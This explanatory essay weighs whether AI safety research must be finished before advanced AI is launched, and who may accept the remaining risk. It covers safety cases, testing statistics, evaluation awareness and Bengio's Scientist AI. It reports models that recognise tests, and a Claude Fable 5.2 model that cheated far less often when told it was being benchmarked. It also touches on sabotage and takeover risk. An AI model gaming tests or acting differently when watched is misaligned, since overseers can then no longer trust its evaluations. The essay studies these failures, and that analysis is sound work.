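# Whether humanity should finish safety research before building advanced AI, and who may accept the remaining risk

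## The two questions and the words they use

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all intellectual tasks. They would lift it only if there were "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and they also require "strong public buy-in".

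The signatories have little else in common. *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that they included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also wrote to the heads of the major American AI developers, though he did not expect them to sign. Reported signature counts differ. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number above 50,000, the statement's site has shown 71,390, and another of the institute's pages lists 134,015.

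The sentence contains two demands that are easy to confuse. The first is that the people who study these systems know how to build them safely. The second is that the people who would bear the danger have agreed to it, or that somebody with a right to decide for them has.

Answering one question leaves the other open. Suppose a company has finished a superintelligent system and only has to switch it on. If rival laboratories have tested the design for years and found no way for it to slip out of human control, and voters across the world know this and approve, the launch is safe and agreed to. If the chief executive instead switches on the same system one night without a vote and tells people in the morning, and nobody comes to harm, the launch is still safe. But it is also imposed, because a handful of people staked everybody's future on being right. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle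 accelerator near Geneva, is a mild precedent. Some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Before it started up in 2008, physicists had concluded that they could not, and the governments behind the project had approved it without anyone polling the rest of the world.

Or keep the vote and change the machine. This time the best estimate is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, every voter knows it, and a large majority still votes yes, perhaps because many of them are old or ill and hope for cures. That launch is dangerous but agreed to. Astronauts on the space shuttle were in a somewhat similar position: two of its 135 flights killed their crews, and people who knew the danger went on volunteering. (The likeness is imperfect, since an astronaut stakes her own life and a worldwide majority stakes the minority's too.)

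If the one-in-ten machine is launched without a vote, the launch is both dangerous and imposed on people. Some insiders see the present course of AI development this way. The researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

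A company could therefore show that its system is safe without having permission to launch it, or win a vote without making the system any safer. The two demands overlap in the word "safely", because no amount of testing brings the chance of disaster to zero. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, explains that he signed because he wants the risk to be very low, "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". He doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe; people reduce the risk of most dangerous things to an acceptable level, because going without them has drawbacks too. Scientists can estimate how much risk is left, but deciding whether it is acceptable is a different sort of judgement, even where an industry has numerical standards, and scientists have no special claim to make it for everyone else.

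### The basic terms

Advanced AI is AI able to match or exceed people at most intellectual work. It includes both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence. The boundaries are unclear even in the institute's own documents. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin (2026) writes "most" in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. A prohibition based on the press release's definition would apply sooner, because AI would meet that definition first.

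Safety research is work to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend and stay open to correction, and to check whether they do. The checking matters because a system could be perfectly safe without anyone having good grounds to think so, and the condition of scientific consensus would then not be met.

The 2025 signatories want agreement that superintelligence *will* be done safely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which unions, religious groups and campaigners back, has the same two conditions, but in the text on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, scientists need only agree that it *can* be done safely. The difference matters because an engineer might establish that a safe design exists, but it is harder to establish that the leading company will use it with rivals close behind, and that is only partly a matter of engineering.

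Launch is the step after which people could no longer undo a failure of advanced AI. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, ever met the statement's two conditions. Probably very few did, but people could keep redesigning cars after crashes, whereas a launch, by definition, allows no second try. Treating launch as a single moment is a simplification, since the real process may be gradual. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, attributes part of the danger to every advance. This "step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast.

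An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. This could include a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold power over them. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if civilisation recovered.

Residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after developers have taken their safety measures. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from everything other than advanced AI, such as disease or nuclear war. Because background risk is a rate, it has to be converted to a probability over the waiting time before it can be compared with residual risk, which is a one-time chance. Adding up the rate over the waiting time gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the event happens in that time is 1 − e^(−H). In the worked example in *Risk Ceilings and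 Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 a month gives H = 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11 percent. A hypothetical background risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 4.9 percent over fifty years. Anyone who proposes to wait fifty years for a lower residual risk has to weigh that 4.9 percent against the reduction in residual risk.

Legitimacy is a body's right to decide for others, whether or not it decides correctly. Public buy-in is a matter of people's attitudes, which a pollster can measure, and a legitimate parliament can pass an unpopular law. The signatories did not specify whose buy-in they want, and the poll that the institute released with the statement covered only the United States.

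### Pauses, pacing and prohibitions

Even people who agree about the statement disagree about what to call it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The Center for AI Safety listed it under the heading "Superintelligence Moratorium", and CBS News called it a ban "for now" in the headline of *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. The measures differ in what they stop and, more importantly, in what ends them.

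A pause is a short halt by the developers themselves. The best-known proposal for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium, which is an official halt, usually for a set time, if the labs did not pause quickly. O'Brien noted that no major AI company complied. Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company.

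The signatories were already making both demands in 2023. They wanted systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and they wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they set the length of the halt in months, regardless of what researchers found in that time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees the appeal of a fixed term, since nobody can dispute whether it has run out. However, developers who expect it to lapse can spend the time preparing for a burst of work the day after it ends.

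Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up, without stopping development. It is the aim of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that the tools would be for use "if it ever becomes necessary".

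The 2025 statement, by contrast, calls for a conditional prohibition, a ban that governments lift once stated conditions are met, however long that takes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an example of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they expect that the halt could last decades. The conditional part has little precedent. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most instead deal with a state that wants to leave early. He also describes a trade-off that bears directly on "broad scientific consensus". A good condition should track the real level of risk, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met, but research progress is hard to define unambiguously.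 As a compromise, he recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation specifies the conditions.

A permanent ban has no such conditions. In an exchange with the signatories that Mowshowitz recounts, the policy writer Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, said he would have kept quiet if they had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Ball's objection does raise a real difficulty. A conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, requires somebody to judge whether superintelligence has become safe, and the evidence may have to come from systems close to the kind it forbids.

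### Why the question is a practical one

At the end of 2026, frontier AI can write code, do mathematics and research, use tools, and work coherently over long stretches. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) says these abilities make recursive self-improvement plausible. In this process, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. The idea was abstract for decades, but AI companies are now starting to pursue it. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by AI company employees, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

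The fear of catastrophe starts from how companies make these systems. An automated training process sets an AI's billions of numerical weights, rather than engineers writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can say with certainty how the AI will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues argue that a capable enough system with the wrong goals could permanently take power from people, and that extinction would plausibly follow, whether or not the system intended it.

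How likely is that? The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. It asked twice, once for a world in which AI by 2030 is merely a capable assistant and once for a world in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median experts answered:

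| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid row is closer to advanced AI, but its 10 percent is not quite a probability of existential catastrophe. It is too high for that purpose because humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, and too low because it excludes a permanent loss of control that kills no one.

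In 2023, the organisers of an older and much larger survey asked AI researchers more directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 who answered that version of the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Other wordings raised the median to at most 10 percent, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Answers vary far more with who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the mean was 50.5 percent.

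Individual experts differ even more. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of the chance of "doom" range from below 0.01 percent, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Bengio at 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it for something less, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The estimates are therefore imprecise, but they show that the condition of broad scientific consensus is still far from being met.

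## What it would mean to finish safety research

Anyone who wants safety research finished before people build advanced AI has to say what "finished" means, and it could mean at least four things. On the exhaustion reading, researchers have finished when they have tried every known route. On the diminishing-returns reading, they have finished when further work no longer lowers the risk much. On the threshold reading, they have finished when they have shown that the risk is below a set level. On the agreement reading, they have finished when qualified experts agree the system is safe.

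These readings can give opposite verdicts on the same field. Take 1 percent as the set level, purely for illustration, and imagine three situations:

1. A stuck field. Researchers have tried everything they can think of, nothing helps any more, and they openly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent.
2. A thinned-out field. The risk is also 10 percent and plenty of ideas remain untested, but the people who worried have resigned, and everyone who stayed thinks the system is safe.
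3. An early success. The first serious method worked, and researchers have shown that the risk is 0.1 percent. Other methods remain untried, another year of work would halve the risk, and a third of the experts are unconvinced.

| Reading | Stuck field | Thinned-out field | Early success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Finished | Not finished | Not finished |
| Diminishing returns | Finished | Not finished | Depends on "much" |
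| Threshold (1%) | Not finished | Not finished | Finished |
| Agreement | Not finished | Finished | Not finished |

A serious problem with making exhaustion of the known research routes the condition for launch is that a stuck field could meet it while the risk is still high. A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe does not become acceptable because nobody knows how to reduce it. The condition does rule out launching while a promising method is untested, which would be negligent. But researchers find new routes as they work through the known ones, so a productive field might never meet the condition.

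Diminishing returns is a test of whether waiting would still reduce the risk much. In the stuck field it would not, at least until somebody has a new idea, but that is a reason to launch only if launching at a 10 percent risk is better than not launching at all. "Much" is also vague. Halving a risk of 0.1 percent is a large relative reduction but a small absolute one, a twentieth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that reduction would save four million lives in expectation.

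The threshold reading is about the danger itself, but someone has to choose the acceptable level and someone has to determine whether the system meets it. In the forum debate *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, one commenter called these complicated technical questions and doubted that governments would answer them well. The post's writer, a former engineer, replied that people close to a technology become worse judges of its dangers, and that safety researchers may overrate their own remedies. The writer suggested a public body of knowledgeable people with no ties to AI research, like the Dutch agency that advises politicians on the climate. Such a body's estimates would be imprecise, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger shuttle disaster, argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing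 is also a choice.

Agreement among experts is only as reliable as the process that produces it. Suppose seven of a laboratory's ten experts put the risk at 0.5 percent and three put it at 20 percent. If the three resign, the average estimate falls from about 6 percent to 0.5 percent, even though the machine is as dangerous as before.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a milder, real example. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, was checking Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest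 answer on offer was "<50% chance", so even a unanimous result could have meant that everyone put the chance at 49%. Five people chose something else, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 were in the lowest category, and one had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, and that the company followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

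So a launch decision needs something like the threshold reading, checked by agreement among people who are free to dissent. Most of the difficulty is then in showing that the threshold has been met.

### Safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries use a standard form of structured argument, called a safety case, to show with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal beginning of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965; carmakers, hospitals and the regulators of high-rise buildings adopted them later. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that a reactor is acceptably safe to run at a given site. It then breaks this into narrower claims that would together make the main claim true, and gives evidence for each, with an explanation of why the evidence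 supports it. The setting is part of the argument, so a safety case for a model that answers customers' questions does not carry over to the same model running a laboratory.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal to use the method for AI, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took it up as a research agenda the same year. Its researchers have mostly written sketches and templates. One of them uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot carry out the harmful act, such as a new kind of cyberattack. Such arguments stop working as models improve, and it is hard to see how anyone could use one for advanced AI, which is capable by definition. Developers would instead have to argue that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) was the first detailed sketch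 of this kind. It concentrates on low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions cannot by themselves do egregious harm, and discusses high-stakes settings, which include the launch of an advanced AI, as an extension.

Anthropic has published the nearest thing to complete safety cases for real models. It presented its pilot report of October 2025 as a description of the existing level of risk rather than as a safety case, and concluded that the risk of sabotage by its model was "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, it reached nearly the same verdict on Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), out by August, is much longer and builds its main argument about misalignment from eight numbered claims. Some are fairly modest, such as Claim 6, that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model has a pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

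Anthropic's safety work improved over this period, but its risk ratings got worse. In April 2026, it reported better monitoring and assessment than in February, yet it rated its new and more capable model, Mythos Preview, as riskier than earlier ones. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". In August, SiliconANGLE reported that the company had raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. That rating covers cases in which an AI tampers with the systems of an organisation that uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, keeps the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". A claim that safety research is finished therefore needs to specify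 which model it covers, because researchers might finish with one model and have to start again, from a worse position, with the next.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wants to require structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

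Feakins and colleagues make the more basic complaint that AI developers mostly argue a finished model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. A safety case that starts after the design is over can turn into what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. The complaint seems fair for the early sketches. It is harder to apply to the August report, which has sections on how Anthropic trained the models, although these cover whether training went wrong rather than how to design it so that it could not go wrong.

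In reviewing Anthropic's reports on Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of that review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) again agreed with the conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Weeks of harmless public use are good evidence, and gathering evidence this way is acceptable for a model like Opus 4.6, but with a launch it would arrive too late.

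### How much testing can show

Before launch, much of the evidence has to come from tests. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance is 5 percent, since any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

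This is the "rule of three", which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no trial participant had. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and three million to lower it to 1 in a million. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

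The bound also applies to a single trial, but a launched system would act many times. Suppose it makes a million decisions that could each go irreversibly wrong, and people want at most a 1 percent chance that any of them does. Each decision can then have at most about a 1 in 100 million chance of going wrong. To show that, testers would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure, each as demanding as a real decision.

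*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed budget of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean record is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. If the true rate is that low, evaluators need another kind of evidence rather than a larger benchmark. The theorem covers roughly independent trials. Testers who use each result to look for the next weakness might do better, but how far that would scale is an open question.

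It is hard to make trials independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each reworded a hundred times, and the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, then testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent. Failures after release may not be independent either. Unlike patients in a drug trial, whose bodies differ, all copies of a model have the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make them all fail at once.

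The trials also have to resemble real use. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of medical trials who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A six-week trial cannot reveal harm that begins in the second year. Likewise, if an AI system would misbehave only once it had real power, no number of laboratory trials would reveal it unless the testers could simulate that power convincingly.

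### Tests that models recognise

They are finding that difficult. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 746 records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each beat their predecessors. The experiment did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

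Other evidence is consistent with this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for all six models studied, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

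A safety case depends on whether behaviour changes, and the results on this are less clear. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of what one might expect. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

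A week later, peralice (2026) reported a result of the more worrying kind in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line had barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative. Still, someone who had only the 7 percent figure would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold.

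The two findings point in opposite directions, but both make the calculation less reliable. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials bound only how often it fails in recognisable tests, and the rate that people care about could be higher or lower. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes and that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

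### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that somebody overcomes all this and produces a careful report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the reader should not believe the number. The report can only give the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

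P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely catastrophe would be in that case. Suppose both probabilities are one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

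The following numbers are invented but plausible, and might suit AI better. A developer calculates a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe. Outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, perhaps because the model recognised the tests, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00509, or about 1 in 200. Almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the developer spent years reducing the calculated risk to zero, the total would still be 1 in 200. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

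To estimate how often careful arguments are wrong, Ord and colleagues start from retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals' papers do. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction. Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. The analysis did have a flaw, because it relied on the survival of the Earth and the Moon as evidence. People would have observed that survival even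 in a universe where planets often implode, since only surviving planets have observers. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower.

Risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider were even smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. It contrasts this with a remark the physicist Lisa Randall made in another context, that a low estimate is uninformative if the uncertainty about its assumptions is far larger than the estimate.

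The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. Mangano and a colleague had given three reasons not to fear black holes from the collider, each needed only if the one before it failed. If two independent arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent. AI developers may find it difficult to produce independent arguments, because so many of their arguments rest on the same kind of evidence. If a model can recognise tests, every claim that relies on test results is weakened at once.

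Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so will not end the world. They reason that there is no plausible way in which it could, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal and the two possibilities cancel out. Developers of advanced AI cannot make the same argument, because people have described plausible ways in which it could cause a catastrophe.

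The formula also works against confident pessimists, though they mention this less often. Suppose somebody is 99.9 percent sure of doom but accepts a 10 percent chance that their argument is flawed. If the risk would be 10 percent in that case, their overall estimate should fall to about 91 percent. That is still enormous, but allowing for a flawed argument moves extreme estimates towards the middle, whether they are high or low.

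### Whether any field finishes

An engineer might object that no field has ever finished its safety work. Feakins and colleagues call continued evaluation after release one of the most basic principles of safety engineering; a proper safety case stays open until the owners retire the system. If nuclear engineers had waited for nuclear safety research to end, there would be no reactors. On this view, requiring developers to finish safety research before building advanced AI would amount to a permanent ban on building it.

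The usual reply is that other fields can remain unfinished because they learn from accidents, whereas a failed launch of advanced AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. When an Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996, investigators traced the failure to a leftover piece of code, and later rockets flew without the fault. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman, and the physicists corrected their model.

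That reply is right about launch but too sweeping about everything before it. Weaker AI systems have accidents that people survive, and developers learn from them, as Anthropic did when it changed its risk rating in August. How far those lessons apply to stronger systems is a separate question. The objection succeeds against exhaustion, a standard no active field could meet, but it is weaker against a threshold. A reactor's operator has to show that the risk is acceptable before starting it, and then keeps working on safety for as long as it runs. Bengio sets roughly such a threshold in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he asks for "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He did not think anyone had a method that could supply that evidence for superintelligence, though he thought researchers might find one.

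### The pressure to pass

A good safety test doesn't help if the people in charge ignore the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, make this point in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. They imagine an international project whose safety test has failed three times, and they expect its leaders to "press 'go' the fourth time" because another postponement would be more embarrassing than a few doubts. They cite two precedents from 1986. The Chernobyl operators were running a safety test that three earlier attempts had failed to complete, and NASA launched Challenger after three delays, although engineers at the contractor that made its booster rockets had warned against it.

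Two hand-picked disasters are thin evidence for a "human limit" of three delays, especially since a fourth delay that prevents a disaster rarely gets into the history books. The paper's own notes also complicate the count. The earlier Chernobyl attempts were spread over 1982, 1984 and 1985, and the three delays counted for Challenger leave out another postponement a month before. The pressure to go ahead is more believable than the number. According to the paper, the Chernobyl operators expected to lose their jobs if they failed to run the test. The leaders of an AI project would face pressure for longer, perhaps for decades, while researchers kept promising cures for cancer if they relaxed their caution a little.

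Repeating a test weakens it even when everybody is honest. Suppose that an unsafe system has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developers can try four times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent. Real developers would change the system between attempts, which helps if they fix the underlying fault and makes things worse if they only teach the system to pass. An outsider who sees only the fourth result cannot tell which happened. To judge a pass, the outsider needs a record of every failed attempt and what the developers changed after it, as well as a test that the developers have not seen.

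## How much can be learned before the systems exist

Nobody has yet built the systems whose launch would be irreversible, so nobody can test them. People who want safety research to come first therefore have to say how much of it researchers can do before those systems exist. Some think that theory can and should come first, because engineers should know why a design is safe before they build it and do not need the newest model to work that out. Others think that most useful safety work needs the real systems, or close precursors, because without them researchers can only guess what will go wrong.

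How much researchers can learn before advanced systems exist affects when a halt would be worthwhile. A long halt is productive from the first day if they can develop the theory in advance. But if they need the real systems, a halt that comes too early is mostly wasted, and the best time to stop is also the hardest, when dangerous systems are almost ready.

### Routes that do not need the newest models

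Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is an attempt to prevent the danger through design, before the system is built. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the danger to the way companies train current models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for answers people like has an incentive to manipulate them. Bengio and colleagues propose a system that only predicts and has no stake in what happens next.

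It would work in three stages. First, software converts the training material into statements that distinguish claims from facts. An advertisement for a drug becomes a record that a certain company claimed, on a certain date, that the drug was safe. The predictor then has to explain why the company made the claim, instead of learning to talk like the company. Second, developers train the predictor to estimate how probable any statement is, given these records. The target is the Bayesian posterior, P_n = P_0(· | D_n), which is what someone would believe if they started from the prior P_0 and updated correctly on the dataset D_n. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world.

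Third, separate code that people can inspect decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the log-odds of a given harm if the answer goes out with the log-odds if the system stays silent. For a probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the difference is above a preset threshold, the system withholds the answer. For example, if the harm has a 0.1 percent chance under silence and a 1 percent chance after an answer, the difference is about 2.3.

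Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a catastrophe would require many errors in the same direction. Suppose a disaster needs 50 underestimates of harm, each with a one-in-ten chance of arising by accident. If they are independent, the chance of all 50 is 10^−50. But if one hidden quirk of the network could cause all 50, the chance is that of the quirk, perhaps one in a thousand. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that such linked errors are rare to begin with and that training does not push towards them.

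By July 2026, this route had produced a conditional proof. The first stage exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm. The guarantee also depends on the data, so an honest predictor will miss a hazard if the records contain no hint of it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, adds that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or larger agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in April that he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Critics doubt this and worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, since frontier systems are advancing fast and are so expensive to match.

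A second route is to seek mathematical guarantees about what a system does. The design combines a model of the system's surroundings, a specification of what must not happen there, and a program that checks a proof that the system's plans meet the specification. For an AI that runs a power grid, the model would be the equations of the grid, and the specification might be that no line ever carries more than its rated load. The proof would cover every situation in the model, including ones that no tester would think of.

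The weakness is in the other two parts, the specification and the system model. The grid can fail despite a flawless proof if the model left out trees that fall on power lines. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that formal guarantees hold only relative to the specification and the system model, and that writing a correct specification is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the result is usually well-formed but often has the wrong meaning. The only approach in production use was monitoring agents as they act, which gives guarantees one or a few steps ahead. If it is this hard to specify office tasks correctly, it is difficult to imagine a correct specification for "do not disempower humanity".

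Nobody could write a model of the whole world by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn such models in a form that people can analyse mathematically. In some settings, researchers can already measure how far a learned model departs from the environment it simplifies, but the full proposal is still a "vision", as the paper calls it.

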